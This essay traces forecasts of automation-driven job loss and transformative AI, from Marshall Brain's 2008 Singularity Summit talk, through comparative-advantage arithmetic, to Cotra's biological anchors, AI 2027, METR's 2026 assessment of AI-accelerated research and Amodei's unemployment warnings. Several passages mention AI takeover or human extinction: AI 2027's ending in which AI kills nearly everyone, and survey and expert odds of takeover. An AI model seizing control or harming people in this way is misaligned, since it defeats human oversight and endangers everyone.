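Hughes and Moravec were two of the most prominent people in transhumanist circles. Both expected machines to become far more capable than people and thought governments should provide for the people those machines replaced.

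### The Singularity Summit of 2008

Five years later, the Singularity Institute invited Brain to speak at its third Singularity Summit, on 25 October 2008. Klein's (2008) announcement on SL4, *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)*, described him as the author of *Robotic Nation*, so the organisers presumably knew what he would talk about. The Montgomery Theater in San Jose seated 500 people, and the event sold out, according to Daily Grail's *Singularity Summit 2008*.

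A notice on the blog Laughing Squid defined the singularity as an "event horizon" in the predictability of technology, past which "present models of the future may cease to give reliable answers". The wording was probably the organisers' own, though the blog did not attribute it. Under this cautious definition, today's models may fail, but somebody might still be able to build better ones.

The day began with a conversation between Vinge and Bob Pisani of the business channel CNBC. Modha (2008), who also spoke that day, called the conversation the highlight in *Singularity Summit 2008*. David Wood, who was in the audience, wrote the fullest account the next day, *The Singularity will go mainstream* (Wood, 2008). He reported that Vinge still expected the singularity by 2030, barring a major disaster. Vinge also told Pisani that "classic trendline analysis is seriously doomed" and that planners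 should compare scenarios instead.

Vinge, the person most responsible for the idea of a prediction horizon, also forecast job losses at the same event. Kevin Dick, who reviewed the event on his blog, paraphrased him as saying that the number of jobs suitable for humans would shrink as people outsourced their thinking to machines. This agrees with what Vinge had written in 1993 about automation reaching increasingly high-level jobs.

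The economist James Miller expected people who came to believe in the singularity to avoid long-term investments and lengthy training in skills that technology might soon make useless. If Brain was right, this would leave them badly prepared, because they would have neither the savings that Hanson recommended nor a new trade.

Brain's talk was called "The Implications of an Increasingly Automated Economy". Wood described it in one sentence as a talk about robots replacing McDonald's staff, shop assistants, drivers, construction workers and teachers. Another reviewer, writing as "retired urologist", said Brain expected free-market policies to concentrate wealth at the top and wanted governments to plan for this now. Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize Foundation, drew the opposite conclusion from similar facts. He thought rich individuals gave money away more efficiently and drove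 innovation.

In *The Implications Of An Increasingly Automated Economy*, their introduction to the talk, Brain's hosts at IEET described "outrage from the libertopians in the audience". Brain was a fellow of the institute and Hughes was its director, so this account does not independently confirm Hughes's version. Wood mentioned the spontaneous applause for another speaker's robot but no outrage at Brain. Perhaps people were angry mainly in the blog posts they wrote afterwards.

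Hughes quoted three of those posts to mock them, and the arguments may have been better in full. Dick wrote of Vinge's remark that "economic history contradicts this theory". He thought Brain should not discuss the economics of robots without understanding economics. Patri Friedman, a libertarian who had co-founded the Seasteading Institute that year to promote self-governing communities at sea, accused Brain of "zero-sum thinking". He said that David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage trivially refuted some of Brain's claims.

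Friedman also predicted that household robots would stop wanting to do chores within five years of learning how, because a robot clever enough to help would demand an income. Greg Burch had made much the same objection to Broderick in 1999. Both arguments are flawed because manufacturers would have good reason to build robots that don't ask for money.

Jason Pratt objected to government help, writing, "Let's let the chips fall where they may this time." He thought laws against child labour had been unnecessary because parents stopped sending their children to factories once they could afford to. He expected anything the government did to "soften the blow" of automation to make the next problem harder.

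Pratt thought Brain wanted a shorter working week and longer unemployment benefits. In 2003 Brain had said that a shorter week would be outstanding but that every trend pointed the other way. He had also dismissed bigger welfare programmes by asking who would want to be on welfare. Either he had changed his mind by 2008 or Pratt had misunderstood him.

### Unpredictable except for the market

In his reply, Hughes accused the critics of inconsistency for applying unpredictability to "everything except the magical capability of the market". They had come to a conference about a break in history so deep that nobody could predict what would follow, yet they were sure that people would still find jobs, because displaced peasants had once found work in factories.

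Anyone who believes that old patterns stop at the singularity is inconsistent in expecting workers to keep finding new jobs, since that is one of the old patterns. But none of the remarks Hughes quoted shows that Dick, Friedman or Pratt believed the future was unpredictable. Hughes inferred that they did from the subject of the conference, but many people at the Singularity Institute, including Yudkowsky by then, expected superhuman machines without believing in a prediction horizon.

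The critics also had a good reply, because Brain's forecast was mostly about the years before any singularity. His robots of 2030 clean floors and flip burgers, and he wrote that they could not think creatively. Someone who believes in the event horizon can consistently use economic history to predict the years before it. *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* later stressed that automation had led to re-employment for centuries. For the years beyond the event horizon, Friedman could say that comparative advantage is arithmetic and does not depend on past trends. Nielsen had argued in 1998 that mathematical limits would bind a superintelligence too. And if nothing about the future of work were predictable, that would undermine Brain's forecast as much as Dick's.

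This reply makes the critics consistent but leaves them less reason for confidence. History supports them only if a machine that can do most ordinary jobs affects workers as the tractor did, which Brain denied. For the rest of their argument, they would have to rely on comparative advantage.

The clearest case of someone using the singularity to dismiss Brain comes from outside this dispute. In June 2009 Paul Fernhout, a reader with a background in AI and robotics, recommended the essays to an email list about open manufacturing. In *Marshall Brain's Robotic Nation & comments*, Fernhout (2009) admitted that they had not impressed him at first. He had thought that the singularity was coming, so of course jobs would disappear, and that "we have bigger things to worry about", such as self-copying robots destroying humanity. He had also thought Brain was droning on about "this one boring issue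 of jobs".

Fernhout had thought mass job loss was obvious and unimportant beside the danger of extinction, which is close to Yudkowsky's answer to corwin. He did not think the future of work was unknowable. He later changed his mind about the importance of job loss because he came to believe that the values people took into the singularity might affect what came out of it, so they should deal with problems like poverty beforehand. He wrote that he had never voiced his earlier contempt. Other readers may have felt the same and said nothing, in which case the archives would not show it.

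### What comparative advantage promises

Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. What matters is how much of one product each has to give up to make another. The same reasoning applies to a person and a machine. Suppose an hour of an AI's time costs $1, and that the AI and a human worker can each make two products, A and B:

| | Units of A in an hour | Units of B in an hour | Units of A given up for each B |
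|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Human | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The AI is a thousand times better at making A and two hundred times better at making B. But the human gives up only two units of A for each unit of B, while the AI gives up ten, so the human should specialise in B.

If anyone can rent as many AI hours as they like for $1 each, competition will push the price of A down to a tenth of a cent and the price of B down to one cent. A human who makes half a unit of B in an hour will earn half a cent. That is five times what he would earn by making A, but it comes to only $10 for 2,000 hours of work a year.

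Friedman was right, then, that people would still have something to do and somebody to trade with, but Brain was right to worry about whether they could live on what they earned. In a country with a minimum wage, nobody could legally hire this worker, and he would be unemployed in the ordinary sense.

The result depends on several assumptions, most importantly about the supply of AI. In this example, an hour of human work is always worth one two-hundredth of an hour of AI time, so for the human to earn $20 an hour, the AI would have to rent for $4,000 an hour. That could happen if chips or electricity were very scarce and AI could be used for extremely valuable work. But companies would then have an enormous incentive to build more machines, and each new one would lower the rent. Hanson's model ties wages to the cost of machines in the same way.

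The cost of living matters as well. A worker who earns half a cent an hour can still buy half a unit of B or five units of A with an hour's wage. Before the AI existed, an hour of work would have produced half a unit of B or one unit of A. If people needed only A and B, and could make both with nothing but their own labour, the AI could not make them poorer.

But people also need land and energy, and the AI's owner can get far more out of an acre than a human worker can, so the owner can outbid the worker for it. The worker may then be unable to afford the field where he used to grow his food, even though he works as well as ever. The post *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky's point that Ricardo's law does not guarantee that "horses won't get sent to glue factories after cars roll out". Horses could still pull carts after 1920, but they had become worth less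 than their feed and stables.

An example in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* shows how large this problem is. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, both gain: he gets twice as many hamburgers for his energy, and the AI spends 10 joules to get a video that it would have needed 20 to make. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the person used. It saves 10 joules by trading with him and would gain about a thousand times as much by acquiring his energy. Ricardo's argument depends on each side keeping what it owns. Laws would have to guarantee that, and they would not stop the person from selling his energy to pay the rent.

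The example also assumes that hiring somebody takes none of the AI's time. An hour of this worker's time is worth the same as 18 seconds of the AI's. If the AI needs more than 18 seconds to give him instructions and check an hour of his work, its owner is better off without him. Hughes made a cruder version of this point when he asked whether people trade with ants. An ant could carry crumbs off a table, but explaining the job to it would take more effort than the job is worth.

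Finally, unlike the AI in the example, Brain's robots were not at least two hundred times better at everything. If machines can cook and clean but can't teach or repair a boiler, displaced cooks can look for work in teaching and repairs. Their pay will then depend on how many of them can learn the new work and how many customers want it, and will not fall to the cost of a machine. Friedman's argument is much stronger while machines can do only some jobs, which is the period Brain was mostly writing about. It still doesn't guarantee good wages, because 50 million people looking for the same remaining jobs would push down pay in those jobs.

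### The dates so far

Several of Brain's early dates have passed.

| Date | Brain's forecast | What happened in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Customers order every fast-food meal from a kiosk or a similar system | Most still ordered from a person |
| From about 2013 | Unemployment grows and nobody can stop it | Unemployment fell until 2020 |
| 2015 | Airlines might start to do without pilots | Two pilots still flew every airliner |
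| About 2016 | Automated systems have removed five million retail jobs | Shops employed slightly more people than in 2001 |
| About 2020 | Shops can run entirely on robots | A few shops had no cashiers, but people still stocked the shelves |
| 2025 | Robots that see and move roughly as well as people reach the market | Companies sold humanoid robots, but these were much clumsier than people |

The kiosk forecast appears in the early copy of the essay but not in the later one. McDonald's installed kiosks in most of its restaurants about ten years later than Brain expected, and kept hiring people to cook and hand over the food.

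He did much better on computing. In November 2020 Sony released the PlayStation 5 for $499, with a graphics chip that performs about 10 trillion operations per second. Brain had named almost exactly that speed and price seventeen years earlier. He was far too optimistic about memory, since he expected a terabyte and the console has 16 gigabytes. The main lesson is that processors reached the speed he predicted on time without bringing the robot shop assistants he expected.

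Brain was also right that computer vision would improve enormously within twenty years, but vision was not the only thing holding robots back. A Slashdot reader made a better guess about the bottleneck in 2003, writing that people would be in trouble only once engineers could imitate human fingers, wrists and ankles, because robots were strong but had nothing like human dexterity.

Brain expected burger flipping to be easy for machines and creative thought to be hard, but programs were writing passable essays and computer code before any robot could clean a hotel bathroom by itself. His main forecast, for 2030 to 2055, cannot be checked yet, but the first jobs at risk may be the office jobs he left out of his total of 50 million.

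The jobless recovery that Brain and Hughes cited in 2003 did not last. By early 2005 the country had as many jobs as before the 2001 recession, although most of the lost manufacturing jobs never came back. Hughes proposed another test in his post about the Summit, written as the economy was collapsing. If the recovery over the next one to five years created as few jobs as the one from 2002 to 2005, he wrote, that would be a clue that companies were starting to find machines a better investment than workers.

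By that standard he was right. The number of jobs did not return to its early 2008 level until 2014, so the recovery took about two years longer than the previous one. Fortune (2016) still listed a recovery "that brought few jobs" among the reasons for the sudden interest in robots and the future of work. But the recovery continued, and unemployment fell from a peak of 10% in October 2009 to 3.5% in 2019, the lowest rate in about fifty years.

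Hughes's test is flawed because weak spending also makes companies slow to hire. Bell's test, which Hughes had quoted in 2003, is better because it includes productivity. If machines are replacing workers throughout the economy, each remaining worker should be producing much more. Output per hour grew quickly after the 2001 recession, which gave Brain and Hughes some reason for their suspicion at the time. In the 2010s it grew by only about 1% a year, much more slowly than it would have if robots had been taking over the work.

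## Forecasts of transformative AI since 2016

Since 2016 most detailed forecasts of advanced AI have come from grantmakers, AI safety researchers and surveys of people who work on AI. Some of them had decisions to make, such as how to spend a charitable budget, so they tried to be more exact than Vinge, who gave no probability for his window of 2005 to 2030. They also mostly dropped his claim that people could know little or nothing about what came afterwards.

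### An event defined by its effects

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky was about to make the risks of AI one of the priorities of the Open Philanthropy Project, the grantmaker he ran, now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

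Under his more detailed test, an AI would qualify if it could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that went on to cause such a transition. It would also qualify if it could do the work in most of the full-time jobs of 2016, or in jobs that paid over half of the world's wages, for about what it would cost to employ people. Surveillance systems or autonomous weapons would count if they themselves drove the transition.

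This definition depends on an AI's effects, not on what its mind is like. An AI that was very good at designing experiments but bad at most other things could meet it. The definition is also incompatible with the claim that the future is unknowable, because anyone who forecasts transformative AI is predicting that the world will change at least as much as it did when people took up farming or built factories. Historians can describe those earlier changes in detail, and people can ask whether the economy is growing ten times faster without understanding a superhuman mind.

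Karnofsky was very uncertain about when transformative AI would arrive, and wrote that the question had many features he associated with developments that are "nearly impossible to forecast". He still put the chance of it arriving within twenty years, by 2036, at 10% or more, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put it at 1% or more. He didn't rule out lab-grown meat competing with ordinary meat over the same period either, but he put the chance of that at 5% or less.

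Karnofsky reached his estimate mostly by talking to three young researchers, one of whom, Dario Amodei, now runs the AI company Anthropic. They had listed the kinds of reasoning machines could not yet do, and saw no problem on the list that clearly needed decades of trial and error. Karnofsky admitted that the three were his friends and not a representative sample.

Nobody can be sure that an AI meets a definition based on its effects until those effects have happened. People also disagreed about how large the effects had to be. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) criticizes the inconsistent use of the term, which some writers applied to changes like those from electricity or the internal combustion engine and others to something far more drastic. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving made clear in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that it meant the drastic kind.

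### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Karnofsky's colleague Ajeya Cotra based her forecast on a model instead of conversations. In the AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she described transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Hanson had suggested in 1998 that a doubling time of two years might be too slow for Vinge's scenario, so Cotra was forecasting a milder event than Vinge's.

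Like Kurzweil, Ajeya Cotra started from the brain. He had estimated the computing needed to run something like a brain, but she estimated the much larger amount needed to train one. Her report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, contains several estimates that assume the algorithms of 2020. The lowest, 10^24 operations, was the computing a brain does while a person grows up, at 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds (about 32 years). The highest, about 10^41, covered the nervous systems of all the animals in the evolutionary history that led to humans.

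She put most of her weight on the estimates in between, which were for training a neural network about as capable as a brain. These estimates depend on how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on whether it did well. If each piece of feedback takes a thousand seconds of action instead of one, training takes a thousand times as much computation.

Cotra then worked out what developers could afford each year:

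E(t) = S(t) · F(t) · A(t)

S is the most that anybody would spend on training one model in year t, F is the number of operations a dollar buys, and A is how much more each operation achieves because of improvements in algorithms since 2020. E is the resulting training budget, in operations at 2020 efficiency. The chance of transformative AI by year t is roughly the chance that training it requires fewer than E(t) operations. Using this method, she estimated a 50% chance by about 2050.

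Cotra's lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of 10^17, which makes her uncertainty about brains explicit. Her model converts that uncertainty into a spread of dates. Kurzweil had reported a single year, so readers had to redo his arithmetic to find out how much it depended on his assumptions.

Two years later, Cotra expected transformative AI sooner. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median moved from 2050 to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) reported in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. She changed her forecast because progress had surprised her, she had come to think that cheap training with quick feedback might be enough, and she had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative.

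The model's main error was its estimate of algorithmic progress, which had nothing to do with biology. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing. But she had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. Over ten years, the first rate makes algorithms 14 times as efficient and the second 59,000 times. She had warned in the report that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

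Software advanced faster than hardware, whereas Vinge had expected it to lag behind and had therefore called it the strongest argument against the singularity.

Yudkowsky had criticized the whole approach in 2021, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that the amount of computing a brain uses is almost no guide to how much an AI will need, because engineers would find designs that work quite differently, and he noted that Moravec had made similar forecasts decades before. Karnofsky replied that he used the report to set a loose upper limit on how long AI would take, not to predict the year. The record so far is consistent with both views. Better algorithms outweighed the biological estimate, as Yudkowsky expected, and they moved the date earlier, as an upper limit allows. However, an upper limit around mid-century is not much help in choosing a career.

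### Two questions, 69 years apart

Karnofsky had put little trust in surveys of researchers because he suspected that people answered without much thought. The best one he could find in 2016 covered about 100 leading AI researchers. Half of those who replied saw at least a 10% chance that machines would be able to do most human professions by 2024.

In late 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a combined forecast of a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were asked separately about every *occupation*, and that combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

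Taken literally, the two answers cannot both be right. Surgery consists of tasks, so machines that are better at every task are also better at surgery. Both questions told respondents to consider only feasibility and ignore adoption, so employers' slowness can't explain the gap. The survey assigned the questions at random, so differences in expertise between the two groups don't explain it either.

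The gap must come mostly from wording. Before answering, people who got the question about occupations had to estimate when several specific ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, would be automated, and to name one they thought would be among the last. Somebody who has just pictured an operating theatre may well give a later date than somebody thinking of "tasks", a word that suggests something short with a clear right answer. Some probably also imagined patients and hospitals objecting, regardless of the instructions. Grace and her colleagues said they did not know the cause.

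The 2022 survey had put the date for tasks at 2060 and the date for occupations at 2164, 48 years later than in the 2023 survey. Within the 2023 survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks gave a date 69 years later. Forecasts that vary this much with the year and the wording are weak evidence about when anything will happen. They are better evidence that few AI researchers thought superhuman machines were impossible or that their consequences could not be judged. Most thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, but between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

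### AI 2027 and its revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI's policy staff in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain, in which AI agents take over the company's programming, then its research, and become superintelligent. The group says it wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, then discarded the whole draft and wrote it again. Trends in computing and benchmark scores guided the early part. The group also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, and took comments from over a hundred readers.

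The AI 2027 scenario has two endings. In one, the leading AI company races on and its AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, dates superintelligence to early 2028 at the latest and the start of space colonisation to around 2030. The scenario therefore continues for about two years past superintelligence, the point where Vinge placed the limit on prediction.

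*AI 2027* called predicting how superhuman AI would go "an impossible task", like predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, but still worth trying. It described its account up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because from 2027 on AI would be speeding up AI research and straight trend lines would be less useful. This is Vinge's milder claim, that a model stops working, applied to a specific year. *AI 2027* responded to this limit with a guess detailed enough that other people could say where it was wrong.

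Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a prediction that the events in the scenario would all happen in 2027. In November 2025, seven months after publication, the authors added a note that 2027 had been the single most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, for instance, had put his median for the arrival of a superhuman programmer at 2030.

The sharpest technical criticism came from a blogger called titotal in June 2025. One of the group's models was based on the length of tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In one version, each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings fit into fifty months, whether the AI starts with tasks of an hour or of a second. The model therefore produced an early date almost regardless of how capable current AI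 was. Lifland accepted several of titotal's points and changed the model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group conceded that the method had "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knew what length of task corresponded to a fully automated programmer.

Its preferred replacement uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the programmers at AI companies. The method assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2026 that uplift was 2, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that a company could do without human programmers when uplift reached 20. On these estimates, the extra speed would grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, reaching that level in May 2028.

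This is less sensitive to its inputs than the old model. Estimates of present uplift range from under 1.2 to 4. The low figure comes from a study of programmers whose investigators thought it was too low, and the high one from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may overrate their own tools. The same calculation gives May 2029 for an uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 for an uplift of 4. But the calculation covers only programming, and the forecast still depends on a guess about how fast everything else would follow.

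The group's published dates have gone back and forth.

| When | What the authors forecast |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | A new model puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for that milestone moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again, with reality moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace |
| November 2026 | All the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

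The first change appeared in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), and newspapers reported it as a retreat. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group complained of substantial errors in that coverage. It explained its move back to earlier dates in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). FutureSearch, a more cautious forecasting company that had worked with the group, noted that the group drifted towards FutureSearch's position during 2025 and then "snapped back".

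The AI 2027 team also graded its own forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, it calculated that at the slower pace observed so far, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the overall score of 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark results and data centres. On the measure most central to the scenario, how much AI was speeding up AI research, progress had reached only 17% of what the team predicted. The team replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. Revenue is fair evidence that AI is useful, but customers can pay a great deal for AI that does little to speed up research.

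One of the August revisions was in line with Max More's view. The earlier version had mistakenly left out the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from a better algorithm. Including this delay made very fast takeoffs less likely in the forecast. Earlier in the year, Kokotajlo had expected about one year between automated coding and superintelligence, and Lifland about two, which is close to the line between a hard takeoff and a soft one.

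### What people now say about the far side

The forecasts differ most in how much they cover after the event.

| Forecast | Event | Method | Stated uncertainty | Coverage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | Hardware trend | Surprised if before 2005 or after 2030 | Scattered speculation |
| Karnofsky, 2016 | Change like the industrial revolution | Talks with researchers | At least 10% by 2036 | Size of the change |
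| Cotra, 2020 | Growth ten times faster | Training cost against budgets | Even odds by about 2050 | Rate of growth |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines better at every task | Pooled opinions | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | Odds of good and bad results |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | Superintelligence | Trends, role-play and a written story | 2027 likeliest, medians later | Two stories, to about 2030 |

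Vinge's image has survived better than his claim that the singularity limits prediction. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, opened his essay *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He then predicted that systems able to work out new insights would probably arrive in 2026, that robots able to do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027, and that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes.

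Altman accepted a limit on prediction in science, where he found it hard even to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035. He thought he could foresee everyday life, and he expected the change to feel gradual to people living through it, because exponential growth looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Mike Lorrey had said much the same in 1998, when he described a horizon that recedes as people approach it. The black hole metaphor suits Altman's version better than Vinge's, since physicists expect someone who falls into a large black hole to notice nothing special at the event horizon. But Altman gave no method or probabilities for the 2030s, and he has an interest in predicting a gentle singularity because he sells AI.

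The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse rejected the idea of a prediction horizon more thoroughly in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argued that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. They illustrated this by imagining the past hundred years compressed into ten, while people thought and governed at their usual speed. The thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis would then have lasted about 31 hours.

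MacAskill and Moorhouse accepted that many of the resulting problems could be left to superintelligent machines, which would understand them better. They thought this approach fails when a decision has to be made before the machines are good enough to help, or when whoever is ahead at the start can determine the outcome. Their examples include stopping a small group from using AI to seize power, agreeing on who may claim resources in space before anyone can reach them, and deciding how to treat digital minds that might deserve moral concern. They also wanted governments to start using AI for advice early, so that officials could keep up.

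This requires much less foresight than Hanson's attempt to calculate the wage, because they needed to know only that a problem was likely to come up and that acting early would be easier. They did not assume that their list of challenges was complete, and its last item was "unknown unknowns". Some of the preparations could turn out to be useless, and nobody can tell today which ones. But Bostrom's 1998 objection applies here too: someone who thought that what follows the singularity was completely unknowable would have no grounds for preferring a transition protected against dictatorship to any other kind.

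### Vinge's window in late 2026

When Vinge died in March 2024, his forecast of greater-than-human intelligence by 2030 could still come true. The best evidence on whether it will concerns the mechanism that he and Good relied on, machines helping to build better machines.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. It examined internal data on models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

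Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index combining many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the speed-up. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year.

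The figure is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered it to 1.4. The benchmarks also consist mostly of problems with clear answers, on which one would expect machines to improve fastest. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

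Even so, the assessment changed some forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a speedup reached five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather keep its AIs and fire its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AIs. Their individual estimates of the chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

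Three months earlier, even the group's fastest forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Either research accelerated very suddenly or the model behind the forecast was badly wrong about the present, and the group could not determine which part of the model had failed. This is a poor record for forecasts only three months ahead, but it doesn't show that the new dates are too early, because the model underestimated the speed-up.

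Other forecasters partly agreed with them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thought that some people were overreacting. He reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. In the trade press, Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that some experts thought superintelligence might arrive the following year. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an older piece from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gave "powerful AI" only about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027, though that deadline falls before most of the dates in the November forecasts.

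These forecasts are not independent. The METR report was the largest single influence on Lifland and his colleagues, and Mowshowitz was writing about the reaction to it. Much of the shift therefore rests on one assessment of one company. Mowshowitz wondered why anyone had needed three people from METR to believe what the companies had been saying for months.

Vinge's event has not clearly happened, but many of the people who follow the subject most closely expect it within his window, and some expect it two or three years before the window closes. The 2023 survey's forecast is later, but its respondents had not seen the AI of 2026. Vinge's other expectation, that a hard takeoff might come "without obvious precursors", looks less accurate. If an intelligence explosion is coming, METR has measured its early stages over a year in which people were still doing much of the research and publicly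 debating what to do.

The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Lifland and his colleagues want a slowdown, starting with an industry-wide pause and followed by an international agreement. Vinge believed in 1993 that competition would defeat any such attempt.

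## Jobs in AI forecasts since 2021

The forecasts of November 2026 are about when AI will take over AI research. People who expect that soon disagree about whether mass unemployment will come first and how much it would matter. Karnofsky has argued that it may not come first. Dario Amodei, one of the three friends Karnofsky consulted in 2016, has been warning about mass unemployment since 2025.

### Karnofsky on which comes first

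Karnofsky argued on his blog Cold Takes that if AI replaced America's three million or so truck drivers, they would get other jobs, as displaced workers have for centuries. AI would keep them out of work for good only if it could do better than them at nearly everything an employer might pay for. He listed work that looked hard to automate, such as caring for people who want human company, doing intricate work by hand, supplying training data where AIs struggle, and working on small, picturesque farms. This work might pay well, because automation elsewhere would leave customers with more to spend on it.

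Lasting mass unemployment would require machines that could do everything that, say, a tenth of people can do. Karnofsky thought this could take human-level language, logic, motor control and social skill, and that a machine with all of these might not be far from doing the work of scientists and engineers. He saw "a solid chance" that AI able to automate science and technology, which he calls PASTA, would come before AI that makes low-skilled workers unemployable, because a machine can design experiments without being able to comfort a patient.

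Yudkowsky's versions of 1999 and 2004 relied on an AI improving itself too quickly for employers to have time to use it. Karnofsky's argument works even if AI improves slowly, as long as the two kinds of AI arrive close together or PASTA arrives first. But he reached a similar conclusion, writing that once PASTA exists, "we have bigger things to worry about". Fernhout used the same words in 2009 to describe his own early reaction to Marshall Brain.

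Karnofsky offered this as an intuition and wrote that the usual view, that unemployment will come decades before the stranger effects, "could certainly end up being right". He also set temporary unemployment aside because he saw no reason to think it would differ from ordinary job turnover. This dismissal is the weakest part of his argument. Truck drivers are less than 2% of the American labour force, so other employers could absorb them. But if AI displaced clerks, programmers, translators and call-centre staff within the same five years, competition for the remaining jobs could leave them much poorer even if they all found work.

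### Amodei's warning

In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* on 28 May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The American labour force was about 170 million, and about 4% were unemployed, so a 10% rate would put roughly 10 million more people out of work and a 20% rate about 27 million more. Amodei thought this could happen while the economy grew by 10% a year and researchers cured cancer.

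He suggested a "token tax" that would take perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue for the government to redistribute. Axios wrote that this could raise trillions of dollars, but raising $1 trillion a year would require AI revenue of about $33 trillion, more than the whole American economy produced in 2025.

The following week, Fortune (2025) quoted an Anthropic researcher who thought existing algorithms were good enough to automate white-collar work, given enough of the right data. If he was right, companies could replace their office workers even if AI research stopped. Koch had raised a similar worry in 2002.

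Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* that Amodei changed his emphasis several times in 2026. In January he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that might create a lasting underclass. In May he was more hopeful and invoked the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal. Amodei reasoned that if AI does 90% of a job, the worker can spend all day on the other 10% and produce ten times as much. But the employer needs as many workers as before only if customers buy ten times as much. If they buy five times as much, it needs half as many.

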